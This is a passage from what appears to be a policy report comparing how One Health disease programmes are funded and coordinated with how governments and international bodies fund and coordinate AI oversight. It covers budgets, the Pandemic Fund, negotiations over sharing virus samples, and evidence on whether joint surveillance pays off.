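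One solution is to divide the cost in proportion to the savings. The health agency would pay $5 million, agriculture about $2.9 million and environment about $2.1 million, and each would save $1.40 for every dollar it spent. But each agency would then have a reason to understate its savings. If the health agency claimed to save only $3 million, its bill would fall from $5 million to $3 million. If the environment agency also claimed to save only $1 million, the declared savings would total less than the cost and the government would drop the tests. The estimates therefore have to come from a body that doesn't share the cost, such as the finance ministry.

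Mongolia faced this problem with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people catch from livestock or raw milk. According to *Should we be treating animal schistosomiasis in Africa?*, a plan to vaccinate 25 million animals for $8 million at first looked unjustifiable, because the disease cost the public health services only about $3 million. Zinsstag, Schelling and colleagues (2007), in *Human Benefits of Animal Interventions for Zoonosis Control*, describe a model that also counted the gains to herders, patients and their families. The total benefit came to $26.6 million over ten years, or $3.20 for each dollar spent. Agriculture would receive about 58% of the benefit, patients and their households 31%, and the public health services 11%.

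In the model, the agricultural gains are private because healthier animals make herders richer, not the ministry. Merging the two ministries would therefore not have made the campaign pay for itself. The government would still have spent $8 million to save $3 million, so it had to accept that the return would go to its citizens.

In 2000, Mongolia's agriculture ministry budgeted the equivalent of $10.5 million for a ten-year brucellosis vaccination campaign, according to *Representative Seroprevalences of Human and Livestock Brucellosis in Two Mongolian Provinces*. The model behind the economic case assumed that vaccination would cut transmission between animals by 52%. But by 2010 the reported rate of human brucellosis had risen to 229 per 100,000 people, which researchers blamed on failing veterinary services (*Brucellosis Seropositivity in Animals and Humans in Ethiopia*). The economic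 case helped win the budget, but the campaign also needed vets who could carry it out year after year.

### What the World Bank estimated

According to Mazet, Berthe and colleagues in *One Health*, the World Bank calculated in 2012 that six outbreaks of zoonotic disease between 1997 and 2009 had cost at least $80 billion. The bank estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems could avoid more than $30 billion a year in losses.

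The larger result exceeds the roughly $6 billion a year implied by $80 billion over 13 years because most of it comes from a pandemic that had not yet happened. The bank assumed a 1% chance each year of a pandemic costing $3 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $30 billion a year. It also assumed that prevention would always work. If prevention worked only half the time, the expected saving would fall to $15 billion a year, which is still several times the cost.

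COVID-19 made the $3 trillion figure look too low. In 2022 the World Bank estimated that preventing pandemics would cost $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year. The money would pay for better veterinary services, cleaner farms and efforts to slow deforestation. Mazet and colleagues compare this with $30.1 billion a year for pandemic preparedness and report that prevention would cost less than 1% of what COVID-19 cost in 2020.

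By these estimates, prevention is a good investment for the world, but they give a finance minister little reason to pay for it. On the bank's assumptions, 99 years out of 100 pass without a pandemic, and nobody can identify a pandemic that prevention stopped. Much of the benefit would also go to other countries. Mazet and colleagues suggest starting with benefits that a government can measure at home, such as healthier livestock.

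### Money that arrives after the crisis

Most money for health security arrives after an outbreak has begun. *Global and regional governance of One Health* (Elnaiem, Mohamed-Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes a "cycle of panic and neglect" in which governments spend heavily on an emergency and then lose interest. Even the emergency money often falls short. Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and several UN agencies calculated that recovery from the West African Ebola epidemic would cost $9.1 billion. Donors pledged $4.5 billion but paid out $1.4 billion, about 15% of the need.

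The World Bank tried to speed up payment with pandemic bonds. Private investors would lose their money if an outbreak met preset conditions, and donor countries paid them 10 to 12% annual interest for taking that risk. In April 2020 the scheme paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. Elnaiem and colleagues object that the conditions depended on the bank's contracts with investors rather than on how many people an outbreak harmed. The contracts were also so opaque that outside experts could hardly challenge them.

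The African Union's disaster insurance scheme, African Risk Capacity, does better by requiring governments to complete 9 to 12 months of preparation before they can get cover. Without such a condition, the prospect of cheap emergency money can give a government less reason to spend its own on prevention.

Donors also influence which threats come first. When donors sponsored exercises to rank zoonoses in sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of the countries gave priority to dangerous strains of bird flu, although the disease did little harm in any of them. That choice makes more sense for a rich country that fears a pandemic than for a veterinary service whose farmers lose animals to brucellosis every year.

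### Plans without budgets

Governments have written many joint plans that they have not funded. By the time the UN General Assembly met on drug resistance in September 2024, 178 countries had national plans against it, but only 11% of countries had budgeted money to carry them out, according to the self-reported survey figures available then. The assembly set a target of 60% by 2030. A government can satisfy an international commitment by writing a plan, which costs little, but to fund the plan it has to take money from another programme.

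The Philippines' Inter-Agency Committee on Zoonoses, which brings together the departments of health, agriculture and environment, receives only 2 million pesos a year for its operations, or roughly $35,000. In *One health in the Philippines*, Dayapera, Sy and colleagues (2024) reviewed official documents, interviewed seven key officials and advisers, and held workshops with government bodies and outside organisations. They found that agencies often draw up their plans and budgets on different timetables. An agreement to survey farms together can therefore reach one department after it has committed its money for the year.

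Much of the work also falls to local governments, which in rural areas often lack staff, equipment and money. The country has a firmer arrangement for disasters, under which local governments set aside 5% of their main grant from the national government and put 30% of that into a quick-response fund. They can spend this money on an outbreak, but it cannot replace a regular budget for monitoring animals when nothing seems wrong.

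### When the donor leaves

After 1990 Mongolia could no longer depend on Soviet support, and its health and veterinary services ran short of money. State disease control broke down, and reported human brucellosis rose from 4.9 cases per 100,000 people in 1990 to 67 in 1999. Mongolia was also privatising its economy, so the loss of Soviet support was probably only part of the cause.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was for years one of the largest funders of One Health work. It spent about $200 million over ten years on PREDICT, a project that looked for dangerous viruses in wildlife and trained laboratories in some 30 countries. The agency let PREDICT's main funding end in September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. PREDICT probably would not have stopped the pandemic, but laboratories lost support just before they needed it.

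The cuts of 2025 went much further. The new US administration froze foreign aid in January, cancelled most of USAID's programmes by March and closed the agency in July. The cancelled programmes included STOP Spillover, a $100 million project that helped countries in Africa and Asia keep animal viruses from infecting people. The damage is hard to measure, partly because the cuts also ended some of the surveillance that would have revealed it.

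Denmark's ministries have funded the country's antibiotic monitoring for three decades. Poorer countries can't always do the same, but they can ask a donor to transfer the costs to them in stages. If a ministry pays a tenth of the salaries in the first year and a little more each year after that, it learns early whether its own government values the work.

### The Pandemic Fund

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to pay for pandemic preparation. It pools money from governments and foundations and gives grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and training. Donor governments and governments eligible for grants have equal numbers of votes on its board, so donors alone do not set the priorities. A country normally applies with an international body such as the WHO or FAO, which handles the grant.

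The fund awarded about $885 million to projects in 75 countries in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. It says these grants attracted about $6 billion more, but that sum includes development loans and governments' own spending, some of which would probably have happened without the grants. Even if countries had spent the whole $885 million in one year, it would have covered only 3% of the $30.1 billion estimate for preparedness.

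Most of the projects run for several years, so the results so far mainly cover how much money the fund has committed, not how many outbreaks countries have caught early. The fund has also been drawn into responding to emergencies. In 2024 it rushed about $129 million to ten African countries during an mpox outbreak. The board shares out votes but cannot make anyone contribute, and the United States was the fund's largest donor before the aid cuts.

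### Budgets for AI oversight

Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies new tasks in June 2026 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, relies on existing appropriations to fund them. The Service also notes that the Treasury's budget for fiscal year 2027 included no specific request for the clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration sent that budget to Congress in April, before the president signed the order, so the omission is not evidence of neglect. Until Congress provides more money, the Treasury has to fund the clearinghouse at the expense of its other work, while most of the benefit goes to hospitals, utilities and software users.

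CISA, which must help states and infrastructure operators under the order, is in a more difficult position. The administration asked for $2.49 billion for the agency in 2027, $386 million less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The $700 million cut mentioned in other reports is the value of the programmes that CISA would lose, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026). CISA would also receive about $300 million and hundreds of staff from an office that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so the $386 million figure understates the cut to its existing work.

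Some of the deepest cuts would fall on work that mainly benefits other organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a centre whose software analyses risks across sectors would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget. A team that studies risks to infrastructure would lose more than half of its $64 million. CISA would carry out about 240 fewer security tests for infrastructure operators, a 60% reduction, and employ 71 fewer of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. But a programme that protects the federal government's own networks would gain $66 million for equipment. The budget does add eight posts to help other agencies support their sectors.

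This is what we would expect from the invented poultry example, but politics could also explain it. The administration has distrusted CISA since the 2020 election and thinks states should do some of its work. Congress may not agree to the cuts. It greatly reduced the $490 million cut that the White House requested the year before.

More money would not quickly repair CISA's loss of staff. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had left since the president took office. In March 2026 CISA had fewer people than the 2,865 posts the 2027 request would pay for, and it planned to hire about 300. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that roughly 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance in September.

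The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a tiny budget by comparison. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give the centre less and still comply.

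The administration's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, with money for testing cyber, chemical and biological risks and studying Chinese models (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Assuming one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre could employ 112 specialists instead of 44 if it spent nothing on computing power. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress.

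A bill to put the centre into law cleared the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a procedural rule limited the funding in the bill to $20 million, less than the administration had requested. The bill would authorise this spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

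Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly $80 million a year, according to a comparison in ABC News. The 2027 request would raise the American centre's budget to about a third of that. Transformer doubts that even British levels of funding would give the centre the authority to do its job. The British institute also relies largely on developers' cooperation, but it can hire enough people to test a new model within days of getting access.

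### Pooled funds, earmarks, levies and borrowed staff

Governments have four main ways to pay for joint work on AI.

| Design | Stability | Independence | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Lasts while contributors keep paying | Good if no contributor dominates | A joint board |
| Earmarked line in each agency | Usually renewed every year | Limited, because the money stays inside a department | The legislature sets the amount and each agency spends it |
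| Industry levy | Steady while the industry does well | Strong against budget cuts, weaker against the industry | The regulator, within limits set by law |
| Seconded staff | Ends when the home agency recalls them | Weak, because their careers depend on the home agency | The home agency |

A pooled fund comes closest to solving the problem in the poultry example, because the agencies share the cost and decide together how to spend the money. In the United States, however, a clause that Congress repeats in its annual spending laws generally forbids agencies from jointly financing an interagency committee unless a statute specifically approves it. Without that approval, the Treasury, CISA and HHS could not agree to pay a third each for a joint AI secretariat.

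Earmarked lines avoid that obstacle and let Congress see what each agency spends. They work less well when a threat falls outside the category they fund. Before COVID-19, US global health money went mainly to particular diseases, especially HIV, which left little for unidentified diseases. Similarly, an AI budget line limited to hacking would not cover a model that was dangerous because of its skill in biology. Congress could also protect one agency's line and cut another's, leaving a joint project with two thirds of its staff.

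A levy is easier to design for AI than for zoonoses because a few large companies build most frontier models, while zoonotic viruses have no manufacturer to charge. A 0.1% charge on an illustrative $100 billion of annual sales would raise $100 million a year, ten times the testing centre's 2026 earmark. US drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now cover well over half the cost of reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA negotiates targets for review speed with the industry every five years, which critics see as pressure to approve drugs too quickly. The pressure could be worse in AI, where a handful of developers would pay most of the levy. Fixing the levy by statute, with no negotiation over the speed or outcome of tests, would give them less influence. It would still miss foreign developers that publish their models' weights and sell nothing in the country.

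Existing levies also favour some sectors. The main supervisor of national banks is funded by fees from the banks and does not need Congress to approve its budget every year, so it can hire AI specialists when it sees a need. The HHS office that helps hospitals prepare for threats depends on yearly appropriations. If joint work relied on whatever each agency could spare, finance could contribute more than health and would probably have more say.

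Seconding staff is the quickest option because it needs no new budget. Kenya's zoonosis unit began this way, with one epidemiologist from each ministry. But an agency that is short of staff will lend the people it can most easily spare, or recall them in an emergency, when the joint body needs them most. CISA would have trouble lending anyone at present. Secondments work better if the joint body pays the salaries and the home agency agrees to a fixed term of, say, two years, so that it can hire a replacement in the meantime.

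## Coordination between international bodies

International organisations that deal with disease or AI have to reach agreement among themselves, because they have no equivalent of a prime minister to settle their disputes. The same government may also want different things from each organisation.

### How the Quadripartite works

Each of the four bodies in the Quadripartite has its own member states, governing body and budget. Governments usually send health officials to the WHO's assembly, agriculture officials to FAO's, environment officials to UNEP's and chief vets to WOAH's. A country's health ministry can therefore press for faster reporting of animal disease at the WHO while its vets resist the idea at WOAH. Leaving one body does not end a country's membership of the other three. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and *Addressing the interdependencies* (Zhao, Calmy and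 Kazatchkine, 2026) interprets this as a shift towards selective bilateral agreements.

The partnership's legal basis is a memorandum of understanding. The heads of the four organisations signed it on 17 March 2022, with UNEP as an equal partner, according to WOAH's *Quadripartite Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) signed for a new era*. They have since renewed it until 2030. The memorandum helps the bodies plan and raise money together, but gives them no power over governments.

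The four bodies take turns as chair, and FAO handed the role to the WHO in April 2026. The expert panel that defined One Health advises all four. Drug resistance has its own joint secretariat, which the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR (2025) traces to a 2019 request from the UN secretary-general. The bodies also report jointly on countries' progress against drug resistance. PAHO's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* explains that the second of these reports relies mainly on a survey in which countries assess themselves.

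The international bodies' rules for reporting disease remain largely separate. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, examined them while governments were still drafting the Pandemic Agreement. WOAH's codes listed 117 animal diseases as priorities for surveillance. SWP read the International Health Regulations as requiring a country to notify the WHO only once a disease was spreading among people. WOAH could therefore know about a new virus in livestock for months before anybody had a duty to tell the WHO. UNEP took little part in the joint surveillance work, although it could warn the others when a changing climate moves disease-carrying insects into new areas.

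### The Joint Plan of Action and the Lyon summit

In 2022 the four bodies published the One Health Joint Plan of Action, which was meant to run until 2026. Its six tracks cover health systems, epidemics, long-established diseases such as rabies, food safety, drug resistance and the environment. The plan recommends actions to governments and international organisations, as WHO's *Implementing the One Health Joint Plan of Action at national level* describes. Governments that ignore the recommendations face no penalty.

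According to *One Health in a Fractured World*, the plan mostly produced further planning documents, such as the national roadmaps that came out of regional workshops. In April 2026 FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, told the heads of the other three bodies that implementation was still uneven and that gaps in capacity and a lack of lasting finance were holding it back (FAO 2026, summary of his speech). His organisation had been chairing the partnership, so he had little reason to play down its success.

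That meeting took place around the One Health Summit in Lyon on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. WHO's *Quadripartite partners and global stakeholders step up coordinated action* (2026) lists five results:

- an extension of the expert panel through 2027, with a further phase planned until 2029;
- a common framework on bird flu, shared with the UN convention on migratory species;
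- a taskforce to connect the bodies' training programmes;
- a renewed campaign to end human deaths from dog rabies by 2030;
- a project to bring veterinary services into national pandemic planning, with simulation exercises to test it.

The bird flu framework could help with the reporting problem because it covers surveillance and risk assessment across species. None of the five was a successor to the Joint Plan. Instead, the four bodies extended the plan in August to run until 2029. WOAH's *Quadripartite collaboration extends the One Health Joint Plan of Action to 2029* says the extension is meant to give countries predictability. It also says progress will be reviewed during the extension, which means the bodies extended the plan before they had finished reviewing it.

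A small correction after Lyon suggests that the partners guard their independence carefully. WHO (2026) announced a global network of One Health institutions, but two days later it amended the text to say that it plans to launch the network and will invite the other three partners to join.

### One Health in the Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would turn some of this into law. WHO calls it a legally binding instrument. Article 5 requires governments to promote a One Health approach and to take measures against the causes of pandemics where people, animals and the environment meet. They must also keep their national policies under review and promote joint training for staff from different sectors.

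These duties are loose because each applies in line with national law and circumstances. A government that already runs an occasional course for doctors and vets could argue that it complies. The 2023 draft that SWP studied was more specific about the causes that pandemic plans had to address, including climate change, changes in land use and the wildlife trade. The agreement also gives the WHO no authority to prescribe national laws or order measures such as lockdowns.

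The One Health duties in Article 5 do not yet bind any government. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted a disputed annex on a separate issue, the sharing of pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications.

### How a rule on sharing viruses became a bargain

When a laboratory finds a dangerous new virus, scientists elsewhere need samples and the genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines, and the annex addresses this need. Countries that supplied this material in the past saw companies profit from it while their own people waited for the products. Article 12 of the agreement therefore puts access and benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

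In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year to finish the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two models under discussion in July. In the African countries' version, countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union's version would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several kinds of access. The EU worries that strict contracts from the first day of research would slow scientists down and drive companies to get their viruses elsewhere.

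Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases, binding contracts and a permanent identifier that follows each sample and its sequence. They differ over whether anybody may download the raw data. This matters because a country that has released its data to everyone can no longer withhold it if the vaccines don't arrive.

Deadlines raise the same difficulty. At talks in September, many richer countries wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may not yet threaten anyone. One delegate from a developing country said that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while richer ones refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Negotiators also disagreed over whether the list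 in the definition of these pathogens should begin with "including" or "comprised of". The second wording would fix what the system covers and therefore what companies would owe. This account comes from *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' case.

A simple calculation shows why they insist on contracts. Let *B* be the value of the benefits a country has been promised, *q* the probability that it receives them, and *C* the cost of reporting, such as lost trade. If it considers only these, it gains from sharing when

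*q* × *B* > *C*

Suppose a government would lose $30 million by reporting an outbreak and is promised benefits worth $100 million in return. If the promise is vague and has a 20% chance of being kept, its expected value is $20 million, so the government does better by staying silent. A contract that raises the chance to 60% makes reporting worthwhile, because the expected value is then $60 million. Real governments also want outside help with an outbreak, so silence is less attractive than these invented figures imply.

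Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that access to data gives countries little bargaining power, because other countries may hold the same virus and it is hard to prove which sequence a company used. He would impose the obligations when a manufacturer asks to sell its product, because governments have reliable power over it then. This would also reach American companies that want to sell in countries that join the agreement, even though the United States has left the WHO.

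Negotiators met again for two weeks in November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states still aim to put the annex before the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

A rule on sharing evidence about AI models could become the same kind of bargain, with the roles reversed. Poorer countries often have the virus samples that richer ones need, but a few rich countries and China have most of the frontier models and the evidence about them. Other governments have little to offer in exchange except access to their markets. Love's argument applies well here, because a government can demand test results from a developer that wants to sell to its banks and hospitals. It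 fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, since there may be no sale to block.

### What the international AI bodies can require

Several international bodies work on AI, but no equivalent of the Quadripartite coordinates their work. A UN General Assembly resolution created two of them in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and released a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, first met in Geneva a few days later.

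Government testing bodies coordinate on more technical work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have tested AI agents together and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on automated testing. The British and American institutes belong to it, but China was not a founding member.

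The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the main economies. In November 2024 it warned that many banks could come to depend on the same few AI suppliers, and that banks using similar models could all make the same trades at once. In a second report in October 2025, it examined how authorities could monitor these risks and found that their efforts were still at an early stage.

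| Body | Can it require anything? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No, it reports evidence and does not prescribe policy | Military uses |
| UN global dialogue | No | Military uses; sector regulators attend only if their governments bring them |
| Network of testing institutes | No, each member has only the powers its own government gives it | Health, finance and energy regulators have no seats of their own |
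| Financial Stability Board | Not legally, but members agree to review each other's progress | Every sector except finance |

The Financial Stability Board has the most influence of the four because its members are regulators. A central bank that agrees to a recommendation in the board can make it binding on banks in its own country. The testing institutes mostly lack such powers, so if they find that a model is dangerous, they have to persuade someone else to act.

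If the faulty update from the earlier example reached hospitals, banks and utilities in thirty countries, the institutes could reproduce the fault, and the Financial Stability Board could help its members compare what was happening in banks. Neither has a duty to tell the WHO that hospitals were using the same model. UN agencies have a working group on AI, but the institutes' network and the board are not UN bodies.

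In July 2026, 29 countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is too new to judge. It may give more countries a voice, but it adds another body that has to coordinate with the rest.

### How ready 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. The report assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Researchers from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

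The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones, and Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades count as "relatively stable arrangements". To count, laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and actions such as exercises had to take place between January 2024 and that date. The report gives no overall scores or rankings.

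| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and standards work | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

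In a sample of 24 countries, a quarter is six and fewer than 30% is at most seven. Most of these governments attend international meetings on AI, but few have an established way to warn each other or have practised doing so. The report cites a better example from public health. In April 2026 the WHO ran an exercise, Polaris II, in which several countries rehearsed sharing information and moving staff during an imaginary outbreak.

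The grades can be generous, because a country can earn the second-highest grade for its laws with a bill before parliament and a single official investigation of an AI product. But the method also ignores general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, and it cannot count anything secret, such as the arrangement through which Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses. Close allies may therefore be better prepared than the figures suggest. The low figures are more believable for countries outside those alliances, which probably get no such warnings.

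The World Internet Conference recommends common reporting fields, specialist contacts in each country, response deadlines and joint exercises. It also recommends international platforms such as itself, so it has a stake in that recommendation.

### Whether voluntary coordination is worth having

Zhao and colleagues argue that purely voluntary arrangements have consistently failed to share medical products fairly when commercial interests conflict with urgent need. The response to COVID-19 supports their argument, since rich countries bought far more than their share of the early vaccines while the international scheme meant to supply poorer countries ran short. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some legal commitment is necessary, whether in a treaty, an annex or a contract.

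The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and the WHO created in the 1960s, spent decades writing food safety standards that countries were free to ignore. Then the agreements that founded the World Trade Organization made the Codex a reference point in trade disputes, and a government with stricter rules might have to justify them. *Embed Multisectoral Governance Mechanisms in the Pandemic Instrument for One Health Action* (Palkovits, Rogers Van Katwyk and Hoffman, 2022) describes how the voluntary standards took on a compulsory character. The trade negotiators could use the standards only because the Commission had already written them.

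Habits of working together can make binding rules easier to agree on. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 with far less conflict than they had over the Pandemic Agreement. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the technical nature of the changes, which built on decades of surveillance practice. But a legal duty does not guarantee enforcement, since the WHO cannot fine a country that reports an outbreak late.

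Voluntary rules work best when they are easy to follow and everyone gains from using the same ones. A common form for reporting AI incidents is one example, because a country that adopts it can read other countries' reports. Voluntary rules work badly when participants have to give up something valuable, such as vaccines during a shortage. Rules that require participants to delay a profitable model, or to reveal a software flaw that a spy agency would like to use, have the same problem.

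Coordinators who can only persuade have trouble even with less demanding requests. The UN's representatives in each country have to win over UN agencies through personal leadership, and Palkovits and colleagues note that these agencies have few obligations to cooperate. Standley and Sorrell are more hopeful about small groups of willing countries, which can act without waiting for the rest of the world. They also suggest adding One Health to trade and climate agreements that already have funding and ways to secure compliance, instead of writing new agreements.

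AI standards could gain legal weight through trade rules, as food standards did. World Trade Organization rules already require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A testing method that the institutes agree on today might therefore carry some legal weight if a standards body later adopts it. Palkovits and colleagues report that industry has had too much influence on the Codex's scientific reviews, and that poorer countries often cannot afford to take part. AI standards could have similar problems. AI developers have most of the relevant experts, so governments that want a say would have to pay for their own hospital, energy and banking specialists to attend.

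## What One Health coordination has measurably achieved

Most One Health committees, plans and agreements rest on the belief that coordination prevents illness or saves money. A government can offer three kinds of evidence for this. It can show that a structure exists, such as a joint committee. It can show that agencies behave differently, such as vets telling doctors about an infected farm within a day instead of a month. It can also show that fewer people fall ill or that the same protection costs less.

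Claims of success often cite only the structures that have been set up. The figure of 178 countries with national plans against drug resistance, for example, counts documents. Changes in behaviour are better evidence, but agencies can exchange a great deal of data without making anyone safer. Supporters of One Health have themselves set a higher standard. According to *Towards integrated surveillance-response systems for the prevention of future pandemics*, cooperation has to go beyond recognising that human and animal health are linked, and improve health, save money or benefit the environment more than doctors and vets would by working separately.

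### How rarely anyone checks

*Implementation of One Health surveillance systems* (Tegegne, Freeth and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven European systems that monitor antibiotic resistance, salmonella and similar problems across sectors. Representatives of each system answered a questionnaire with scores from 1 (weakest) to 4. Two of the questions were whether anyone had evaluated the system's effectiveness compared with traditional surveillance and whether anyone had evaluated its operating costs. The median score for both was 1.

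The same representatives gave a median score of 3 for how far joint surveillance had improved their knowledge of the diseases. They were rating their own work, and few had a formal comparison to support the rating, though they may well be right. For some systems, only one or two experts filled in the questionnaire.

O'Neill, Shafaque and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the governance gap*, collected 3,717 indicators for judging how well countries deal with antibiotic resistance. Of these, 1,427 concern surveillance and laboratories, while accountability and transparency have 22 each. Only 36, or about 1%, concern effectiveness, defined as whether a country has a way to find out if its policies achieve their aims, so even these may record only that a structure exists. The count somewhat overstates the lack of indicators that measure real change, because some of the 765 indicators on careful use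 of antibiotics track consumption, and a fall in consumption is a change in behaviour.

Economists have produced more evidence on results. In *Current evidence of the economic value of One Health initiatives*, Auplish, Raj and colleagues (2024) found 97 studies that weighed the costs of a One Health programme against its benefits. Of these, 78 reported a positive return, 10 reported a negative one, and 9 had no clear result. The 78 positive returns are less impressive given what the researchers compared each programme with.

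| What the study tested | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| A joint programme, with no single-sector alternative | 66 | 49 |
| A joint programme against a single-sector one | 31 | 28 |
| The value of communication, coordination or similar joint work itself (overlaps with the other rows) | 12 | 6 |

A study that doesn't compare a joint programme with a single-sector alternative can show that the programme was worth its cost, but not that joint work was the reason. Most of the positive studies that did make this comparison tested the simpler question of whether treating or vaccinating animals is a good way to prevent human disease. It often is, but a veterinary service with enough money could vaccinate dogs without coordinating with other sectors.

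Of the six studies that found benefits from coordination itself, four are about rabies and one is about West Nile virus in Italy. The sixth is about a South African research project in which scientists studying soil, plants, animals and people shared two vehicles. *Benefits of a one health approach* reports that sharing saved about $6,400, because the project needed 333 trips instead of the 483 it would have needed if each team had driven separately.

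About three quarters of the 97 studies relied at least partly on models. Auplish and colleagues also acknowledge that publication bias may explain some of the good results, since researchers are less likely to publish results from programmes that failed. FAO, one of the four Quadripartite bodies, employed some of the reviewers.

### West Nile virus in Emilia-Romagna

West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes. People usually catch it from mosquito bites but can also get it from donated blood. Fewer than one in a hundred infected people develop a serious disease of the nervous system. Since 2013, the northern Italian region of Emilia-Romagna has used its joint surveillance of animals, mosquitoes and people to decide when to test blood donations.

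Under the older national rule, a province started testing all donations once a person there fell ill. It continued until the end of November and tested again from July to November of the following year. Under the joint rule, testing starts when officials find the virus in any species they monitor, and it doesn't resume the next year unless the virus reappears. Testing can therefore start earlier under the joint rule, and provinces can avoid a season of unnecessary tests.

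Paternoster, Babo Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Economics of One Health*, compared the costs of the two rules from 2009 to 2015 and reported that the joint approach saved €160,921. The region used only one rule at a time, so they estimated what the other would have cost. Adding up their yearly figures separately for the periods before and after the change gives a different result.

| Years | Rule in use | Cost of joint approach | Cost of national approach | Effect of joint approach |
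|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | National | €1.38 million | €2.14 million | Saves €754,000 |
| 2013–2015 | Joint | €3.53 million | €2.94 million | Costs €593,000 more |
| Whole period | | €4.91 million | €5.08 million | Saves €161,000 |

The whole estimated saving comes from the years before the region adopted the joint rule. In the three years of actual use, 2013 to 2015, the joint approach cost about €593,000 more, mainly because of the mosquito and bird monitoring, although by 2015 it was slightly cheaper. The saving is still plausible, because in 2010 and 2011 the region paid for almost 127,000 blood tests under the national rule and found no infected donation.

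The most solid result is that the joint rule caught six infected donations in 2013 and 2014, before anyone in those provinces had fallen ill. Under the older national rule, nobody would have tested them. Laboratories found the virus in this blood, but the harm it would have done is an assumption. Each donation usually provides three blood products, so 18 patients could have received infected blood. Paternoster and colleagues had no data on how many of them would have developed the nervous system disease, so they assumed rates of 0.66%, 10% and 100%. This rounds to 0, 2 or 18 cases, at about €165,000 each in hospital costs and compensation, so the estimated benefit ranges from nothing to €2.98 million.

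The joint rule would have had to prevent about 3.6 cases, or one for every five of those patients, to cover the extra €593,000. That is twice the middle assumption, though the estimate leaves out long-term care, deaths and any loss of trust in the blood supply. The researchers also point out that no patient is known to have caught the disease from a transfusion during the seven years, but this is weak evidence for the joint rule because the national rule applied for four of those years. Several of the researchers worked for bodies that run the system.

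The savings also depend on what joint surveillance is compared with. *Assessment of the Costs Related to West Nile Virus Monitoring in Lombardy*, a study of the neighbouring region, compares it with testing human samples throughout the possible transmission season. Almost any rule that lets testing start later would need fewer tests than that, so the two regions' savings aren't directly comparable.

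Auplish and colleagues also misreport the Italian figure of €160,921 as the cost of illness avoided. It is the difference in what the two approaches cost to run. Someone who read only their review would think the Italian researchers had measured an improvement in health.

### The shared laboratory in Winnipeg

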